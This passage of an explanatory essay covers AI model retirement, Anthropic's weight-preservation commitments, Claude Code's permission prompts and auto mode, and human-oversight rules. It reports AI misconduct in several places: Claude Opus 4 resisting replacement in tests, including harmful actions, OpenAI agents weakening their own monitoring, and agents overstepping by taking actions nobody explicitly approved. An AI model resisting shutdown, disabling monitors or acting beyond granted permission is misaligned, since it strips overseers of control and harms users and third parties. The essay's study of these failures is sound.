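Retirement also affects researchers, who need the same model to check each other's results. Wu's own study, for example, used GPT-4o mini to sort its 61,846 posts, and OpenAI will shut that model down on 14 January 2027. After that, anyone who doubts the percentages can re-sort the posts with a different model, but won't be able to tell whether a different result comes from an error in the original or from the change of model.

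Researchers can't fully study the model at the centre of the protest either. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT during 2025, and offered the updated version to developers only under a name that did not refer to a fixed version. In March 2025 it said it planned to release a dated version, but by the time of Wu's study it had not done so, and had removed the updated version from the API on 17 February 2026. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024, before the behaviour that made GPT-4o notorious. Someone recently asked on the developer forum whether anyone had saved old outputs of GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, and got no replies.

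### The case for withdrawing old models

Running old models takes up computing capacity that a company could use for new ones. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. In a discussion of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted this because OpenAI offers around a hundred models through its API. Another argued that most of the cost comes from answering millions of users, so running an old model once a month would need very little computing power.

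Much of the computing GPT-4o uses would be needed anyway, because its users would otherwise put their questions to GPT-5. But a company has to keep a model loaded on expensive chips for it to answer promptly, even when few people use it, so a model with 1,000 users can cost far more per person than one with a million. This is a good argument for charging more for old models or running them only at certain times, but a weaker one for removing them completely.

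Safety is a stronger reason to withdraw a model. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The version it restored was still sycophantic, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*. Sherwood News reports that a California judge has combined 13 lawsuits alleging harm from ChatGPT, at least some of which involve GPT-4o. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. That count can't show how much riskier GPT-4o was than other models, since GPT-4o was the default in the most popular chatbot for more than a year.

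If a model encourages delusions, its users' wish to keep it can't settle whether it stays available. Those most attached to it may be the ones it is harming, and may be the last to notice. But removing it abruptly can hurt the same people. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who pointed out that the issue is ethically complicated because people who already rely on a model for life advice may suffer when it disappears without warning. Notice should be shorter when the danger is more serious, and people will then need more help with the change.

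OpenAI's conduct doesn't suggest that it saw an emergency. It kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six months after restoring it, and is selling access to older versions through the API for another eleven months. Those versions predate the worst of the flattery, which partly explains why they are staying available longer.

In October 2026 a supporter of GPT-4o proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that people could run it themselves. The proposal asks only for the weights, not for details of how OpenAI trained the model, as the Chinese technology site 量子位 explains in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Publishing the weights would relieve OpenAI of the cost of running GPT-4o and let researchers study it. But once people had copied them, OpenAI could never withdraw the model again, even if it proved harmful.

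### Anthropic's promises about retired models

Keeping the weights without publishing them is a compromise. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released, and of any model it used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Users still lose access to a withdrawn model, but Anthropic can restore it later.

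Anthropic also promised to interview each model when it is due for retirement. Staff ask the model about its development and use, record any preferences about future models, and keep the transcript with the weights. The company did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about being retired, but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more help to users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a trial support page.

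Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes two exceptions the company made. It kept the model available to paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request. After Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, Anthropic also gave it a newsletter for at least three months. Staff review and post the essays but say they don't edit them.

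Anthropic said that it was not committing to do the same for every model. It has since retired seven others, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz called the original promises excellent first steps that went beyond anything at other AI companies, but he wanted some practical way for people to keep using old models, which is still missing for most of them.

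### Whether a model can be an affected party

Nobody knows whether a model has interests that would make it an affected party. Anthropic says it is uncertain, and describes the possibility that retirement matters morally to models as the most speculative of its reasons. The argument for keeping the weights anyway is precautionary, since storing them costs little and deletion could not be undone if models turned out to have experiences that matter.

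Another of Anthropic's reasons concerns models' behaviour and would apply even if they had no inner life. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the test left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will be less inclined to resist if retirement is less final and they have a legitimate way to state their preferences.

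So far, a model's stated preference has affected how, but not whether, Anthropic retires it. Anthropic interviews the model after deciding to withdraw it. Opus 3 said it was "at peace" with its retirement and Sonnet 3.6 was neutral, so neither case shows what Anthropic would do if a model refused. Human oversight requires that people can switch a system off even when it resists, which is a good reason not to let a refusal be decisive.

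It is also unclear what the interviews measure. Anthropic concedes that the answers can depend on the context, whether the model believes the interview is genuine, and whether it trusts the company. Language models will write about their own ending when asked, and OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy as part of the GPT-5 launch. Anthropic suggested the newsletter, and Opus 3 accepted. *The Decoder* expressed scepticism in its headline, *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

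The company that asks a model about its retirement also trained it. Anthropic says that part of the solution to models resisting retirement is to train them to relate to it more positively. That may be sensible for safety, but it makes a calm answer weak evidence of consent, because the training could produce that answer whatever the model's wishes.

Independent researchers could make the interviews more informative by repeating them with different wording and by comparing versions of a model from before and after any training about retirement. A preference that changed with the wording would deserve little weight. If it stayed the same and matched what the model did when given a real choice in a test, it would be better evidence of a stable disposition, though it wouldn't show that the model experiences anything.

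## Permission prompts for AI agents: Claude Code

ChatGPT users could object to the loss of GPT-4o only after OpenAI had decided to remove it. People who use AI agents can often refuse an action in advance, because many agents show permission prompts that ask for approval before they act. This looks like the opt-in arrangement that critics of opt-out rules want, but a user who sees dozens of prompts a day may start approving them all. The prompts then protect only those who notice the rare dangerous one.

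Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, is an unusually well-documented case. It asked users for approval by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began handing most approval decisions to a second AI model.

### How Claude Code asks

A programmer gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer until it finishes. A command can do almost anything the programmer could do, from running a test to deleting a customer database. In Manual mode, the agent therefore stops before most edits, commands and network requests, shows the programmer what it is about to do, and waits for an answer. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation also describes several alternatives.

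| Mode | What happens if the user does nothing |
|---|---|
| Manual | Most edits, commands and network requests wait |
| Accept edits | Edits inside the project go ahead; most other commands wait |
| Plan | The agent writes a plan, and edits wait until the user approves it |
| Auto | Actions go ahead unless an automated check blocks them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything goes ahead |

Manual mode is an opt-in rule and each prompt is a forced choice, so a command can't run unless the user approves it. But users may approve a harmful command out of habit. To stop it, they still have to go through most of the steps of an objection: notice that this prompt differs from the last forty, understand what the command would do, and press "no".

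*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies which found that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them, and that people noticed browser warnings less with repetition. A coding agent's requests are harder to judge than an app's request to use the camera. The agent chooses its commands as it works, so the user has to work out both what a command would do and whether the task needs it.

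### How people answer

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. If one command in 100 were dangerous and users rejected only those, they would still approve 99%.

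However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. The two rates measure different things, since a rejected plan isn't usually dangerous and the user may just want a different approach. But the gap suggests that users are willing to say no when the question is about what they want done. A plan also describes a whole piece of work in prose, while a prompt may show one line of code that the user has already seen many times.

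*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command, though such commands are also rarer than those mistakes.

Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers careful about permission prompts. In the same survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was 61%, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. Reviewing the finished code can't replace reviewing the action, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

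Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70% versus 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did in case heavy users hear about more incidents. This is only a correlation, but it gives little reason to hope that warning people about the risks would make them read the prompts.

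Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners similar questions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. One interviewee complained that using an agent would save no time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most respondents (77%) said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but a third said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so the true level of care is probably lower.

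Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Experienced users also oversee the agent differently. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter summarising an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In effect, they had moved from an opt-in rule to an opt-out rule. This can work well when an agent goes off course slowly, but not when a single command deletes something in a second.

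### The test with 1,053 people

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research company, to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with its automated check's decisions on the same commands.

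The testers refused 143 commands, or 13.6%, and the check blocked 937, or 89.0%. The check blocked 800 that people approved, while people refused only six that the check allowed. Those figures are enough to work out the rest:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the check, the share stopped would have been:

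(137 + 800 + 6) / 1,053 = 89.6%

Adding human review to the check therefore raises detection by 0.6 percentage points, while adding the check to human review raises it by 76.

People also did worse on the commands that the check missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful. They refused only 5.2% of the commands it allowed (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of those it blocked (137 of 937). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed were presumably harder for people to recognise too.

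Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar prompts, explains only part of this. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before much fatigue could have built up, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the commands, or trusted the agent too readily (automation bias). The decline itself is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one swapped prompt, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

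The rate in ordinary work may well differ from 13.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it sells models designed to work for hours unattended. The testers had no projects or data at stake, and people may well be more careful with their employer's live database. The study also gives no figures for safe commands that people or the check refused, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, these limitations would need to have a very large effect to close a gap of 75 percentage points, so the check is probably better than the average user at stopping clearly dangerous commands.

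Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is closer to ordinary work, but users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. The auto mode figure would also be misleadingly low if the systems flagged more auto mode sessions for trivial reasons.

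### When an instruction is taken for permission

The commands in the August test were clearly dangerous. An action that would be fine if the user had asked for it is harder to judge. In March 2026, Anthropic reported testing the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, so the result is compatible with the 11% missed in August. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%.

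In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the check took this to cover a forced overwrite of the shared version, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases it relied too heavily on the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

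Other agents have made the same kind of mistake. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes a much milder case. The researchers set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and it created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, the chatbot said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The draft did no harm, but the setting had appeared to require the chatbot to ask first.

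Inferred permission of this kind fails Simmons's first condition for consent, that people know their consent is in question. Someone who types "clean up the PR" is giving an instruction and has no reason to think a second model will later treat it as permission to overwrite other people's work.

Anthropic's documentation now says that to lift a block, users have to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent may overwrite. Their approval normally covers only one action. The check also treats a limit such as "don't push" as binding until the user lifts it, even if the agent decides the reason for it no longer applies, according to the documentation. A long session can lose the message stating the limit, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the settings for anything important.

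### What independent tests found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the check in April on tasks that were deliberately vague about how far the agent should go. The check failed to stop 81% of the overreaching actions. One cause was that more than a third of the 253 actions that changed something were of a kind it doesn't review. But even among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

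Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 17%, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous. Anthropic has improved the check since then. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it, the share of synthetic attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% after changes. But attacks are a different problem from vague instructions, so this result can't show how the current version would do on the tasks from April.

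Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives a better picture of what prompts can achieve. In its experiment, 113 people who don't work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. The task required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond it, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve each action stopped 59.6% of the overreach.

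That is far better than Anthropic's testers did, probably because the prompts used plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third described overreach. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, about 88% of this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

A second group saw only the actions that an automated review had flagged. The review flagged all seven overreaching actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. A person can therefore undo the work of a check by approving the doubtful actions it refers to them. In auto mode, Claude Code's check blocks the action instead, and Claude then looks for a safer alternative or asks the user.

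Yan let a third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the assistant asked for permission. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about. This group stopped the least overreach of the three, although the comparison is weaker because Yan added some of its members later without random assignment.

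These results can be compared by how much an approval reveals about whether an action is acceptable. The formula for silence in the section on defaults also applies to approvals, with its last term replaced by the share of acceptable actions approved divided by the share of unacceptable actions approved. An approval reveals nothing if this ratio is 1.

| Who approved, and what | Acceptable actions approved | Unacceptable actions approved | Last term |
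|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, dangerous commands | Unknown | 86.4% | At most 1.2 |
| Yan's participants, every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 |
| Automated check, the same dangerous commands | 99.6% | 11.0% | 9.0 |
| Automated check, 52 real overreaching actions | 99.6% | 17% | 5.9 |
| Automated check, vague tasks in Ji and colleagues | 68.1% | 70.3% | 1.0 |

The 99.6% figure comes from Anthropic's sample of ordinary actions in March, so the two rows that use it combine different data. A click from one of Anthropic's testers was about as informative as silence in the invented example, where the term was 1.1. On the vague tasks, an approval from the check was uninformative.

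The last row shows where a question to the user would help most. Software can learn to recognise a command that wipes a disk, but only the user knows whether "clean up" included the copies that colleagues rely on. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark for when agents should ask first, reports that agents acted without authorization in 10.5% to 26.6% of test runs, and did so less often if they asked the user first. Yet according to Anthropic, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. It removes many pointless prompts, but it may also remove some questions that only a person can answer.

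### How automatic approval became the default

Auto mode began on 24 March 2026 as a preview that users had to switch on, and became available to everyone on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would be the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August.

| Customer | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Had never set a default mode | Started new sessions in auto mode and showed a notice |
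| Had chosen a different default | Left it in place, but might ask once about switching |
| Team whose administrator had fixed the mode | Changed nothing |
| Enterprise, API and cloud customers | Kept auto mode optional at first, and promised Enterprise administrators notice before changing the default |

By 12 November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

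Anthropic thus replaced an opt-in rule with an opt-out one. In a terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the first session that starts in the new mode. In the code editor VS Code, it stays until the user dismisses it. A user who misses the notice may still believe that the agent will ask before doing anything risky. The status bar does show the current mode, and one keyboard shortcut switches it back.

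The case for the change is strong. A user who never touches the settings and approves everything is safer with the check than with the prompts. More than half of users had already bypassed some of the prompts, so the new default is probably closer to what most users want. It also saves time. Anthropic says auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers complete about 25% more sets of code changes, though early adopters may have been more productive anyway.

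The people with the most to lose are those who read the prompts. In March Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Users who were content with Manual mode had no reason to select it, because it was already the default. Anthropic therefore switched them to auto mode without asking, while it did ask some users who had turned the prompts off in their settings. The company still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems, but they can follow that advice only if they know that the agent no longer asks for approval.

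Anthropic could have avoided this by asking every user once, with neither answer preselected. Some would have clicked without reading, as they do with other prompts. But asking once how the agent should behave is more like asking users to approve a plan than a command, and they reject plans often enough to suggest that they read them.

### Other companies' agents and the critics

Michael and Roesner compared five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026, and found that OpenAI's products varied widely in how they handled permissions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked for permission by default and offered an automatic review that users had to switch on. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions,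 and the agent opened Gmail without asking.

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to make people choose between constant prompts and automated reviews they can barely see or control. Anthropic's automated review is more open than most, since the company publishes its main rules and lets users add their own. But users can't easily tell what the review has allowed without checking the agent's work.

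Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that auto mode's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

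Willison would prefer to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. This is the idea behind a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can access. A sandbox reduces the burden of objection more than prompts or automated checks do, because files outside it stay safe even if nobody is paying attention. Anthropic agrees that sandboxes are safe, but says they take a lot of maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability, and that many tasks need network access. Resilient Cyber recommends combining fixed limits with an automated check. That seems sensible, since a sandbox doesn't check whether the user wanted the actions an agent takes inside it.

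### People who see no prompt

A permission prompt goes to the person using the agent, but the action may affect colleagues, customers or strangers. About half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues worked on projects with sensitive data. About a third worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, this group reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did.

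In an example Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. In Manual mode, the user would have seen a prompt but might have approved it without checking the name. The job's owner would then have found out only when the work disappeared. When an agent enters another organisation's system, as in the Medicare breach, the system's owner doesn't see a prompt either.

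Users can accept a risk to their own files, but they can't consent for the patients whose records are in a database. They also have less reason to read a prompt carefully when somebody else would suffer most of the harm, because they still benefit from getting the work done sooner.

An automated check can protect third parties better than a hurried user can. By default, Claude Code's check blocks changes to shared infrastructure, commands that would affect other users' jobs, and the publication of personal data that the user hasn't specifically authorised. Anthropic reports that in one internal session, the check stopped Claude from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of specialised chips.

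But the rules still treat the user as the person whose permission counts. A user can lift many of the blocks by naming the action and, if it involves data, the recipient, even when the data is about someone else. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions similarly counts serious harm only if the user hadn't explicitly asked for the action, so neither the 6.3% nor the 2.4% includes harm to third parties from actions a user explicitly requested.

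Third parties would also struggle to object afterwards, because they would need a record of what the agent did. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

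## What human oversight needs in order to work

People who use coding agents approve actions that often affect others. Laws on human oversight extend this arrangement to much of public and working life by placing a caseworker, recruiter or doctor between an AI system and the people it affects. This overseer is supposed to object when the system is wrong. The people affected usually never meet the overseer, so they depend on a stranger to object well on their behalf.

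### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, and will apply to uses such as recruitment from December 2027. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
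2. stay aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
5. interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow bad advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

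Most of this list follows the steps of an objection, from noticing a problem to stopping it. But Article 14 is mainly about how systems are designed. It sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and doesn't expressly require anyone to measure whether they catch any. Overseers who are aware of automation bias may still defer to the system. Another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this helps only if competent people can do the job.

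Under the strictest rule, which covers remote biometric identification such as facial recognition in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them misses 30% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 9% get through (0.3 × 0.3). If the same lookalikes fool both, the figure could be as high as 30%. Countries can drop the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, though a false match can do serious harm in all four areas.

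### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can avoid this restriction by having an employee approve every decision. Others require that officials keep the discretion to override the machine. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines the term.

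Green argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The obvious fixes also did poorly. In some experiments, explanations made people trust a system's recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check.

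Green also argues that oversight rules make bad systems easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green replies that if the court wouldn't allow the tool without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with that oversight. The rules also shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the employees who operate it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion".

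IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner who complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

Green would make an agency justify an algorithm in writing and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved both. This replaces an opt-out rule with an opt-in rule for the agency. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a stricter rule for certain uses by the US government. Each deployment would stay illegal until Congress passed a law permitting it.

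One reply to Green is that overseers sometimes succeed. Green cites child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Another reply, which Johann Laux made in 2023, is that fallible overseers need overseers of their own, much as constitutions have officials check one another. Human involvement can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy, since a person can listen to someone whose circumstances don't fit any of the software's fields.

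Green's claim about human performance has better evidence than the claim that oversight rules help bad systems gain acceptance. The second claim is plausible but rests on examples, and it is hard to know which systems an agency would have abandoned without an oversight rule. Public approval could also become a formality, because the reviewers would have to judge a technical document written by the agency that wants the algorithm.

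### Experiments on catching AI errors

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

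In a 2025 study by the European Commission's research centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Discrimination is one of the main harms Article 14 is supposed to prevent, but a reviewer who sees one application at a time can hardly detect a pattern across thousands.

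In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (a difference of 0.23 on a scale close to Cohen's d). Adding AI tended to help when the person was stronger, but adding a person tended to worsen the result when the AI was stronger. This suggests giving overseers questions they know more about than the system does, such as what a user meant by an instruction.

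Oversight also gets harder as systems improve, because people miss more of what they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in simulated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. If the same rates applied to AI errors, a reviewer would let through errors in 1.6% of cases with a system that is wrong 10% of the time, and in 0.3% of cases with a system that is wrong 1% of the time. The better system is still safer, but the reviewer catches a smaller share of its mistakes. That may partly explain why professional testers refused so few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, in which each tester saw only one.

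### Remedies and their limits

**Forced choice.** An ordinary permission prompt already forces a choice, and people still approve nearly everything. A more demanding version has reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, with 199 participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Answering first also makes reviewers do each case twice, which takes away much of the time the AI was meant to save. The method fails when reviewers couldn't have reached an answer alone, as with a long program they didn't write.

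**Oversight needs fewer and weightier prompts.** Hospitals have long dealt with too many warnings, and a 2006 review led by Heleen van der Sijs found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety alerts. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but the two differ in what they ask as well as how often, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking less often. When people see fewer prompts, something else has to check what they no longer see. Rare prompts don't guarantee careful answers either, since participants in Yan's experiment who saw only flagged actions still approved nearly half of the overreaching ones.

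**Blocking irreversible actions by default** works without anyone's attention, as a sandbox does, so it best suits the weaknesses in the experiments. It has had less direct testing than the other measures, but the evidence on defaults gives good reason to expect it to work. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible and handle the exceptions. Deleting a database is easy to classify. Reading a medical record is harder because it looks harmless, but if the agent then repeats the contents to a stranger, the disclosure can't be undone. The block also loses its value if people need to lift it many times a day, because it becomes another prompt.

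**Planted test cases.** Airport scanners insert images of fake weapons into pictures of real luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. An organisation could do the same with AI errors. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses. But measuring one reviewer takes time. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors has a true catch rate of about 69% to 91%. If one case in 100 is planted and the reviewer handles 40 cases a day, collecting those 50 results takes 125 working days. Pooling a team's results is much quicker. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes, and a high score is little evidence that they would catch kinds of error nobody thought to plant.

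The best evidence for independent audits comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

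Under OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, published in June 2026, developers would hire their own auditors, as in the old Gujarat system. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points to two more weaknesses: the auditors would test whether a developer follows a safety framework it wrote itself, and hardly anyone is qualified to do the work. Khan suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could do the assessments itself. This would avoid the conflict of interest but would not fix the shortage of experts.

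OpenAI has since let outsiders work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's pilot assessors and sets protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Such assessors can see problems before release, but they have this access because the company agreed to give it.

The evidence for representative objectors comes from cases rather than experiments. Victoria Legal Aid's lawsuits helped all of Robodebt's recipients, which individual appeals could not do. A representative needs money, legal standing and accurate information. The Ombudsman lacked accurate information because officials misled it about Robodebt.

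These remedies address different failures. Planted cases and audits can show that oversight isn't working, but they don't stop a harmful action as it happens. A block can, if its designers foresaw that kind of action. An organisation that can afford only two of these measures would probably benefit more from blocking the worst irreversible actions and regularly measuring its reviewers' performance than from adding more prompts.

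### How US drug law uses both defaults

A government that oversees AI developers faces the same choice on a larger scale. It can let developers proceed unless it objects, or make them wait for its approval.

American drug law treats the regulator's silence as permission to test a drug, but not to sell it. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start 30 days later unless the agency orders a halt. To sell the drug, the company needs the agency's approval. The FDA aims to decide most standard applications in about ten months, but if it is late, the drug stays off the market until it is approved.

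The difference reflects how much is at stake. A trial involves a limited number of volunteers under medical supervision, and an ethics board must also approve it, so the FDA's review isn't the only safeguard. Once a drug is on sale, millions of people may take it.

Until 1962, the sale of new drugs in the United States also worked by objection. Under a 1938 law, a company's application to sell a drug took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey had kept it off the American market, but only by repeatedly finding a reason to object before the deadline. The company had also sent tablets to more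 than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for testing, which then needed no permission. Congress responded by requiring approval before sale and tightening the rules on trials.

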